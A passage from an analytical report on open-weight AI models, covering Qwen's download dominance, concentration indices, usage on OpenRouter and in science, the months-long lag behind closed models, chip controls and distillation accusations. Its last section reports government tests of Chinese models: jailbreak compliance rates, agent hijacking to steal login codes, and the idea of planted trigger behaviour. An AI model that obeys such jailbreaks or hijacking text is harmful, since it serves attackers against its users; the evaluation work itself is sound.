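Part of that growth may come from a change in Lambert and Brand's data. Until July 2025 they used monthly figures from Hugging Face for six large developers and removed unusual spikes. From August they used their own daily counts, which cover every developer, and left the spikes in. The change is unlikely to explain a gap of 428 million, since the share of new derivatives moved the same way. But it does mean that the figure of twelvefold growth in a year for China is less precise than it looks.

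### Newer figures

Hugging Face published another download count in August 2026, covering the first seven months of the year. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from a Chinese trade-promotion body, reports that Qwen had about 2.045 billion downloads on the platform in that period, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Qwen therefore averaged about 290 million downloads a month, nearly twice Lambert and Brand's figure for February. The two figures may cover different sets of Qwen models, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is growth.

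Alibaba also claimed more than 3 billion downloads. *Alibaba’s AI models reach 3 billion downloads, outpacing Meta and Google*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says they all occurred in the previous six months, but CCPIT describes them as a running total across all platforms. The running total is more plausible because Qwen had roughly 700 million downloads on Hugging Face before 2026. Adding the 2.045 billion brings that to about 2.7 billion, which leaves a few hundred million for other platforms.

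Counts of derivatives vary just as much. Constellation Research, an American analyst firm, quotes Hugging Face's figures of 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen. Such differences can come from the counting method. In its spring report, Hugging Face counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives by one method and more than 200,000 when it included every model whose page carried a Qwen tag.

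Where the model's size is known, 83% of downloads are of models below 1 billion parameters and 1% are of models above 100 billion, according to the August study as reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Download totals are therefore a poor guide to who supplies open models near the frontier.

### The firms that repackage models

Most people who run a model on their own computer download a version that someone other than its maker has compressed or converted to suit their software. Three groups that do this work, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for more than 22% of downloads in the most recent year that Longpre and colleagues studied. The lmstudio-community group prepares models for LM Studio, an application for running them on a personal computer, while mlx-community converts them for Apple's chips and comfy mostly packages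 image and video models.

Lmstudio-community had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's page and 4.6% for Qwen's. It was the most popular supplier of recent models on the platform, though it trained none of the popular ones.

These groups influence which models people try. A model available in a convenient format on release day will attract users who would never convert it themselves, and Hugging Face writes that intermediaries "steer a meaningful portion of what typical users can run". But these intermediaries are easy to replace. Quantising a small model takes a few hours on ordinary equipment, and another account, Unsloth, already publishes compressed versions of many of the same models. If lmstudio-community dropped Qwen, it could make the models less convenient to use for a week or two, but people could still use them.

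According to 华尔街见闻, Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other company, and many of these were versions tuned for their own chips. Most American open models above 100 billion parameters in that period were adaptations of Chinese ones. When models are counted by uploader, a Chinese model that AMD has converted and uploaded counts as American.

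### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all suppliers:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one supplier's share, written as a fraction. A single supplier gives an index of 1, two equal suppliers give 0.5, and ten equal suppliers give 0.1. Squaring the shares gives large suppliers disproportionate weight. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market with an index above 0.18 as highly concentrated.

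In February 2026, people downloaded Qwen models 153.6 million times and the models of eight leading rivals 71.2 million times, according to Lambert and Brand. Qwen's share of the total was 68.3%, which adds 0.683² = 0.467 to the index, the sum of the squared shares. The index is lowest, at 0.48, if the rivals split the remaining 31.7% equally, and would be about 0.57 if one rival had nearly all of it. Either way, downloads were about as concentrated as in a market with two equal suppliers, where the index is 0.5.

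The result depends on which rivals are in the group. Lambert and Brand list eight for December, and neither Google nor Microsoft is among them. In Hugging Face's count for 2026, Google had a fifth as many downloads as Qwen. If that ratio also held in the February data, and the group was the same as in December, adding Google would lower the index to about 0.38.

Concentration is much lower if the market is widened further to include all uploaders of recent models. Longpre and colleagues publish the shares of the ten largest. The squares of those shares add up to 0.046, and the remaining uploaders, none of whom can have more than 2.2%, add at most 0.01. The resulting index is about 0.05, the same as for a market with 20 equal suppliers.

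Both results are correct, but the index of 0.48 measures concentration among the developers of the language models that people download, while 0.05 measures concentration among the suppliers of files for AI models of all kinds. The first matters more for control over future models, because lmstudio-community can only compress models that a developer such as Alibaba has trained.

Longpre and colleagues also found that concentration among models, developers and countries, as measured by the index, fell after 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion led thousands of people to publish their own versions. It began to rise again in 2025 with DeepSeek and Qwen. They suggest this may be a cycle in which power spreads out after a new technique appears, then concentrates again among a few developers of the next one. The five years of data cover only about one such cycle, so this is a reasonable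 guess at best.

### Where American models lead

A small model usually gets far more downloads than a large one, because it is cheaper to run and automatic tests load it more often. Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) corrects for this by comparing a model with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM = the model's downloads t days after release ÷ the tenth-highest count in its size class at t days

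The score divides a model's downloads by those of the tenth most downloaded model in its size class, at fixed points between 7 and 365 days after release. There are seven size classes, and a score above 1 means that the model would rank among the ten most popular of its size. The comparison uses the tenth-ranked model instead of an average because one very popular model can raise an average about tenfold. Among models of 1 to 5 billion parameters, for example, the tenth-highest count after 60 days was 1.5 million downloads. Qwen3.5-4B scored 4.09, so it had about 6 million downloads by then.

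OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, about the same size, scored 19 after two weeks and 11 after 60 days. A Qwen3.5 model in the same size class never scored above 7.4. In the class above 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 stayed below 1 at every point measured.

Lambert and Brand take this as a sign that American models are relatively popular. The scores support that for gpt-oss but are weaker evidence about American models in general. Few developers had published successful models with 100 to 250 billion parameters, so the tenth-ranked one was easy to beat. By late May 2026, gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, while the next most popular model in its class, an old Mixtral, had 6.1 million. GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, also scored 20 in its own class after a month.

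As of 23 May 2026, an American model had the most lifetime downloads in four of the seven size classes, a stronger showing than one would expect from the national totals.

| Size class (billion parameters) | Most downloaded model | Maker's country | Lifetime downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Qwen3-0.6B | China | 108 million |
| 1–5 | Qwen3-VL-2B | China | 206.8 million |
| 7–9 | Llama 3.1 8B | United States | 152.4 million |
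| 10–50 | gpt-oss-20b | United States | 68.3 million |
| 50–100 | Llama 3.1 70B | United States | 21.6 million |
| 100–250 | gpt-oss-120b | United States | 37.8 million |
| Above 250 | DeepSeek-R1 | China | 24.8 million |

The two Llama models came out in 2024, so they have been available to download for longer than most. Still, a company that wants a mid-sized open model has well-tested American choices. Qwen's overall lead comes mainly from its many small models.

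### What people run on OpenRouter

Download counts show how often people fetch a model, while the marketplace OpenRouter records how much text they process with it. Lambert and Brand obtained OpenRouter's monthly figures for the ten most-used open models. Chinese models' share of that use rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

DeepSeek was the leading company here, with 75.6% of the tokens in June 2025 and 31.1% in January 2026. Xiaomi rose from zero to 27.2% within weeks of releasing MiMo-V2-Flash in December. Meta fell from 37.4% to zero in seven months. Customers evidently switch between models, which they can do on a marketplace by changing a line of code.

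More recently, *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reported that Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 3 to 9 August and American models 9.17 trillion. Open Source For You's *Alibaba’s Qwen Surpasses 3 Billion Downloads Globally* gives a total of 69 trillion for the same week. That would mean models from other countries processed more than a third of the tokens, which is hard to believe, so the country figures probably leave out many models. China's share could be anywhere from about half to nearly four-fifths.

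Token use on OpenRouter had doubled for American models since the previous week and quadrupled for the top model, a new version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash. A single week's figures partly reflect what people are trying out.

Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter's data, arguing that it covers a limited set of users and is skewed towards models that people can't easily get elsewhere. Companies that use Claude or GPT heavily usually buy access directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, or through their cloud provider, and OpenRouter's figures don't include that use.

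### What scientists use

Scientific papers offer a check that doesn't depend on any platform's records. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million full-text articles for the names of language models, then used trained classifiers to exclude papers that only mentioned a model or used one for editing. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a model for research.

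Papers that use a single model family are the most informative, because their authors had to choose. The share of these papers that used OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. Open-weight families together had 44%. Qwen accounted for half of that, with 22%, while Llama had 8.6%, DeepSeek 3% and Mistral 0.8%.

Qwen's position depends a lot on researchers in China. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of 2026 papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight family. Among papers with no visible link to China, 9.2% used a Chinese family and 18.5% used other open-weight models. So a researcher outside China who wants an open model is still more likely to pick a Western one.

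Papers appear months after the work behind them, so these figures understate use of the newest models. The classifiers also make mistakes, and many recent papers lack data on where their authors work. These problems seem unlikely to reverse a difference of 28 percentage points.

Dunivin concludes that scientific dependence is "being distributed rather than dissolved", which is accurate for the choice of supplier. But the new dependence is weaker than the old one, because a laboratory that used Qwen can archive the weights and repeat its analysis years later.

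### Concentration across the measures

The index can also be calculated for OpenRouter and for science from the published shares. Where a source gives only some of the shares, the table shows a range or a minimum.

| What is counted | Date | Largest supplier | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Qwen and eight rivals | February 2026 | Qwen, 68% | 0.48–0.57 |
| Downloads of recent models of all kinds, by uploader | August 2024 to August 2025 | lmstudio-community, 16% | About 0.05 |
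| Tokens on OpenRouter, ten most-used open models | June 2025 | DeepSeek, 76% | At least 0.57 |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, ten most-used open models | January 2026 | DeepSeek, 31% | 0.17–0.27 |
| Papers using one family, open or closed | 2023 | GPT, 81% | At least 0.65 |
| Papers using one family, open or closed | January to June 2026 | GPT, 44% | About 0.26 |

Use of open-weight models is concentrated among a few suppliers, but in science these models have made the overall market much less concentrated. When researchers moved from GPT to Qwen, the concentration index rose among open models and fell for all models together. The combined figure is more relevant to worries about a few American companies controlling access to AI, because Qwen competes with GPT as well as with Llama.

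### Business users

Companies seldom disclose which models they use, so the evidence is mostly examples. Hugging Face reports that more than 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts on its platform. It names Airbnb among the established companies that have become more involved with open models. A verified account doesn't show whether a company relies on an open model, or who made it. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) describes companies as only starting to look beyond American suppliers.

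Products that developers built on a particular model are better evidence. The online retailer Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with some government funding. Its configuration files showed that it was adapted from DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Abeja, another Japanese firm that received government money, built its model on Qwen, and Singapore also used Qwen to build SEA-LION.

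The Rakuten case also shows why surveys may underestimate business use of Chinese models. A customer could use a Japanese product every day without knowing that a Chinese company trained its underlying model. Rakuten itself needs DeepSeek or another developer only for its next base model.

### What downloads miss

Suppose a cloud company downloads Kimi K3 once and offers it to 10,000 customers, while a software firm's automated tests download a tiny Qwen model 10,000 times and nobody reads the output. A download count would show one for Kimi and 10,000 for Qwen.

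Download counts can both overstate and understate use. Longpre and colleagues found that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, automatically downloads an old Meta model that hardly anyone still uses as part of its own testing. They remove such repeats as far as they can, but filtering cannot account for private copies that companies keep on their own servers, or downloads from other platforms such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Lambert and Brand argue that other data follow the same trend as downloads. That holds for China's rise, but not for the ranking of companies, since Qwen leads in downloads and DeepSeek led on OpenRouter.

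The largest omission is closed models. Longpre and colleagues cite a November 2025 paper by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, who found that closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. If open-weight models have a fifth of all use, and Qwen has two-thirds of that, Qwen accounts for about 13% of AI use. This figure is rough because it applies a share of downloads to a measure of usage, and open models have grown since. Still, Qwen may have a smaller part in most people's use of AI than OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

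### Many users of one family

Alibaba has a large share of downloads, but it can't switch off copies people have already downloaded, so its share gives it influence mainly over future models. Longpre and colleagues treated download shares as a measure of economic power in the first version of their paper. A later version refers to "download-based concentration", which is more careful because a free download doesn't commit anyone to the supplier.

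The Bloomberg report in The Straits Times describes how a lead like Qwen's can reinforce itself, because derivatives attract users, who make more derivatives. But earlier leaders had the same advantage and lost it quickly. Mistral's models were the base for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, and Meta's for 44% in August 2024. By February 2026 Meta had 11% and all of Europe had 4%. Developers left each time because another company had published better models or a more useful range of them. This is good evidence that developers aren't locked in, and it suggests that Alibaba will keep its position only as long as it keeps publishing good models, which limits how far it can tighten its terms.

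How easily users could replace Alibaba's models depends on the size they need. A developer who fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model could switch to Llama, Google's Gemma or a small Mistral model after some retraining and testing. Control over small models can therefore remain widely dispersed even if many people use the same family.

Users of the largest models have fewer alternatives. According to 华尔街见闻, the largest new Chinese open model in each of the first seven months of 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. In five of those months, no original American open model reached 130 billion. The exceptions were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, with 952 billion. Users who lose access to Alibaba's new Qwen flagships can switch to models from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. But all four companies are subject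 to the Chinese government, and if it restricted publication, users of large models would be left with a handful of American models and Mistral's.

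## How far open-weight models trail the closed frontier

In tests from 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best publicly available closed models by roughly two to eight months. Much of that range comes from differences between the tests. The gap matters because the case for open weights depends on their being able to replace closed models. A bank that loses access to Claude can download Kimi within a day, but this only helps if Kimi can do the same work.

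### Months, points and dollars

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into its Intelligence Index. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Mistral Large 4 ranks behind the Chinese open models, so it presumably trails Claude by more than 18 points.

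Converting a score gap into months requires knowing when a closed model first reached the open model's score. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) did this for an earlier version of the index. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching an OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model had already reached 60.

The research engineer Sebastian Raschka repeats the exercise for each major open release, using the same older version of the index so that the scores stay comparable. According to HeadTopics' summary of a Gigazine report on his results, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when K3.1 Pro was released. The lag was 95 days for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Ergo, an open model from Amazon. These figures describe the day of release, and the lag grows until someone publishes a better open model. By 3 December, the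 lag for K3.1 Pro had grown from 64 days to 93.

An older model may still do the same job for much less money. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared costs on computer security tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In another pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much.

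The cost advantage is smaller against cheap closed models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. V4 Pro's cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. An Israeli security firm's test in November was also mixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed software flaw, while closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. GLM-5.3, at $10.49, cost more than the cheapest closed model. The firm didn't test any Anthropic models, and its figures leave out part of the cost of a full scan.

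AISI's and CAISI's comparisons also leave out tasks that only one of the models can solve. Someone who can recognise a correct answer and keeps trying until they get one pays, on average, the price of one attempt divided by the chance of success. At a tenth of the price per attempt, an open model is cheaper as long as its success rate is more than a tenth of the closed model's. If an expert has to check every attempt, the open model needs a much higher success rate to stay cheaper.

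### How Epoch AI measures the lag

Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the best open-weight model trailed the frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It has the most explicit method for measuring this lag. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates one score for each model from its results on many benchmarks. For each day in that period, the researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the best model in existence was not significantly better. The lag is the time between the two dates.

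The estimated lag depends on how "not significantly better" is defined. The researchers resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated all the scores each time, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples. When they instead required its estimated score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. In April, for example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind on the stricter test, although the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

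Open-weight models scored an average of 8 points below the closed frontier, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference in score between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 and its GPT-5.5 of April 2026. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months and about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap had widened slightly.

Epoch gives two reasons why four months may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The index also leaves out models that companies haven't released.

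### Tests that developers haven't seen

CAISI's results support the first of those reasons. The agency tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks, which it had chosen before seeing any results. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI found that it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on public tests of school mathematics. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software problems, it scored 74% against GPT-5.5's 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. On a test of abstract reasoning with unpublished questions, the scores were 46% and 79%.

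To combine such results, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI also reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. On a task that GPT-5.5 completes nine times in ten, V4 Pro would succeed about four times in ten. A firm deciding whether to replace one with the other would probably learn more from these success rates than from the eight-month gap.

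*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also found that public benchmarks understate the gap, by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's four months gives CAISI's eight, though the match may be a coincidence. According to the analysis, private tests can also overstate the gap, because testers often use outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a host that runs an open model badly lowers its score. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro on cloud servers it controlled.

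Later models did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model on par with GPT-5.2 overall and with Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity. Those models were released six and four months earlier, respectively. But GLM-5.2 scored only about 42% on PortBench.

AISI's July estimate covered only cybersecurity. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4 Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI concluded that the best open models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. It warned against inferring anything about other abilities from these results, or assuming that later open models will repeat the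 large jumps two closed models made in April 2026.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. GLM-5.2 had completed 11, so the best open-weight result rose by six steps in about a month but was still well short of the closed models' results.

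Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer estimates of the gap. In September, open models trailed closed ones by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. In October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, was six to seven months behind.

| Source | Date in 2026 | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May | Best open models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on the strict test |
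| CAISI | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka's tracking | November | Kimi K3.1 Pro, older general index | 64 days |

Raschka's figure stands out, and it relies on old tests that developers have had a long time to prepare for. Six months is a fair central estimate of the lag in the second half of 2026, though it may be longer for work unlike anything in the public benchmarks.

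### What a lag means for long tasks

Researchers often measure a model by the length of task it can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every D months, the best closed model at month t can handle tasks of length

T(t) = T₀ × 2^(t/D)

where T₀ is the length at the start. An open model that trails by L months can do what the closed one could do at month t − L. Dividing the first length by the second gives the ratio between them:

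closed ÷ open = 2^(L/D)

If the length of task a model can handle doubles every four months, a closed model with a four-month lead can handle tasks twice as long as an open one can. With a seven-month lead, the ratio is 2^(7/4), or about 3.4. So if the closed model can do a job that takes a person eight hours, the open one can do a four-hour job if it trails by four months, and a job of about two hours and twenty minutes if it trails by seven.

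| Lag | Ratio if length doubles every 4 months | Ratio if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 months | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 8 months | 4.0 | 2.2 |

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* estimates that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024, and that GLM-5 trails the best closed models by 5.7 months, or one doubling. The best closed models could complete half of the tasks that take experts a little over three hours, which implies the same success rate for GLM-5 on tasks that take about an hour and a half.

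In the same study, the result depended heavily on the token limit. When the researchers reran the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed and let it use up to 10 million tokens, its task length rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. This 3.4-fold increase equals about seven months of progress if task length doubles every four months. A user with plenty of computing power may be able to make up part of an open model's lag by letting it work longer, but closed models also benefit from working longer.

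### Models the public can't use

All of these estimates start from a closed model's release, but its maker's staff may have had it for some time before that. If a company uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, an open model that is four months behind the product is seven months behind what the company's staff are using. With a four-month doubling time, that raises the ratio from 2 to 3.4.

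CAISI tested GLM-5.2 alongside closed models on ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, and GPT-5.5, the best generally available model in the comparison, scored 41%. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which went only to selected partners, scored 57%. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed Mythos Preview by 36 percentage points, nearly twice the 20-point gap with GPT-5.5.

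Open models soon match restricted ones, though. A joint report by two congressional committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) says an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview had five months earlier. The committees concluded that the United States could no longer count on a six-month lead in cybersecurity. But the developer compared only one skill, and Epoch's broader cybersecurity index still put the lead at six to seven months in October.

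### Computing power and chip controls

Chinese developers train their models with much less computing power than the leading American companies use. Epoch publishes estimates of training compute, given here in units of 10²⁵ FLOP. It labels the figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative.

| Model | Released | Training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | 2.1 | 126.0 |
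| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 50 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max (closed) | September 2025 | 1.5 | 144.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 0.58 | 148.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | April 2026 | 0.97 | Not given |

The computation used to train the largest Chinese models has since grown to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by a rough calculation. That is what Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would take at six FLOP per parameter per token, assuming Moonshot trained it on 32 trillion tokens. If that token count is about right, K3 took roughly as much computation as GPT-4 did three years earlier, a third as much as GPT-5 and a twenty-fifth as much as Grok 4.

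A single model's training run takes a shrinking share of total computing power. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that initial training will take 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, down from 67% in early 2024, while post-training, the later stage in which models make scored attempts at tasks, will take 55%. The overall supply of chips may therefore matter more than the size of the largest run. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

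US export rules account for part of that difference. Since 2022 they have restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on this remote access. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has delayed releases because it can get fewer advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. We would expect both if Chinese firms had been renting much of that capacity.

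Buying Chinese chips is only a partial solution. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's processors, but Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) in a low-precision format and Nvidia's Rubin at 35 to 50. The site suggests the gap between Chinese and Western models could reach nine months, but doesn't show how it got that number. The effect of the new rule will be hard to see before 2027, because companies had already trained the models they released this autumn.

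Better methods, however, help followers keep up with less compute. Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 with about a quarter of the training compute. It used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute and scored 1.8 points lower, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Developers learn from published papers and from each other's models, so a follower can skip many of the experiments that the leader had to run. The leaders use better methods too, so these methods don't put followers ahead.

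### The distillation dispute

American companies say some of this catching up comes from copying. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The House committees, which propose penalties for the practice, made a similar accusation in November and wrote that Chinese developers had used proxy networks to hide their activity.

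Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because only Anthropic can see its account records and the committees relied partly on classified briefings.

If the companies did collect the data, it could have helped them a lot despite being small relative to a full training run. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would total 80 billion tokens, or 0.25% of a 32-trillion-token run. But developers would use such text in post-training, where a small amount of good material can change a model a lot. Worked solutions from a stronger model are especially useful there because they save the trailing developer from finding them by trial and error.

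Copying alone doesn't explain the pattern of results. MiniMax, which Anthropic accused of taking the most, has not led the open models. Z.ai was not among the three companies Anthropic accused, yet CAISI judged its GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model at its release. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an Interconnects newsletter analysis of that model's successor, says the simplest explanation is that Z.ai is very good at its work and has been doing it longer than almost anyone. However, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak results on cyber exploits, since closed models often refuse such requests, which would leave less to copy. This is a plausible guess, but Moonshot could also have trained K3 less on such tasks.

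Better evidence may come from whether Chinese models now fall further behind. Closed developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning, and in October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, so a wider gap would probably mean that distillation had mattered. But the chip rule took effect at about the same time and would also widen the gap, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

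### Do a few months matter?

The lag matters little for much ordinary business, because a model that reads invoices well enough doesn't get worse when a better one comes out. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and software tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annual recurring revenue. They add that hardly anyone had used DeepSeek-R1 for valuable work in early 2025. If they are right, open models crossed an important threshold in the summer of 2026, even though the lag in months had barely changed.

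Customers still pay a great deal for the newest models. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of that difference reflects the Chinese companies' lower prices and free downloads, so it overstates how much buyers value a lead of a few months. But a programmer whose model fails at half of long tasks has good reason to pay more for a model that fails at only a tenth of them.

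The dispute is sharper over AI that speeds up AI research. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI adviser, estimated the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that American companies can slow down for safety only by as much as they are ahead, and wants the lead to be as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Qian argues that the demand for a bigger lead comes more from fear of China than from measurements, since evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models to be behind.

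A constant lag might still become more serious, as the formula for task length shows. If AI research tools cut the doubling time from four months to two, a four-month lag would mean that closed models could handle tasks 4 times as long as open models could, instead of twice as long. Chinese developers, and anyone else with open weights, would get similar tools a few months later and speed up as well, but they would have far fewer chips. Research needs chips both to run experiments and to run the AI that designs them. Although an open model can replace a closed one for a company that writes invoicing software, it is a much poorer substitute for a laboratory trying to catch up with Anthropic.

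## Censorship, security flaws and hidden behaviour in imported models

A bank that replaces Claude with Kimi also gets the behaviour that Moonshot trained into the model. Moonshot can't read the bank's prompts or change its copy, but the weights already affect what the model says about Taiwan, how easily a malicious email can mislead it and how carefully it writes code. Derivatives spread this behaviour further, and the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China warn that products built on such models carry it without disclosing its origin.

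In the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), the chairmen of both committees said that the Chinese models American companies use "are trained by China's censorship regime and introduce hidden vulnerabilities". This statement conflates political censorship, ordinary security weaknesses and deliberate sabotage, which need different evidence.

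| Problem | What would establish it | What people could mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship or slant | The downloaded model refuses or distorts political answers more often than comparable models do | A filter in the maker's own app |
| Security weakness | The model gives in to attacks, or writes unsafe code, more often than comparable models under the same conditions | Missing protections that a closed company adds around its model |
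| Planted behaviour | A trigger reliably produces harmful behaviour, and there is good evidence that the maker intended it | A bad habit that nobody intended |

Intent is the hardest of these to prove, because weights don't record why a developer trained them in a certain way.

### What the US government has tested

Many of the published figures come from CAISI, which is part of the US Commerce Department and has a stake in the rivalry with China. Commerce Secretary Lutnick used its 2025 report on DeepSeek to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI publishes its methods, and it ran the DeepSeek and GLM weights on machines it controlled, so those results can't be due to filters in the developers' own services.

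| Published | Model | Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Exploiting known browser flaws | 32.2% | Leading US models, 76.2% |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hijacking with public attacks | No attack succeeded | Other open models did worse overall |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Agreement with Communist Party talking points | 26% in Chinese, 7% in English | DeepSeek R1-0528, about 26% in Chinese |
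| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Malicious requests using a common jailbreak | Answered 94% | US models, 8% |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Hijacking to steal login codes | Tried in 37% of tests | US models, 4% |
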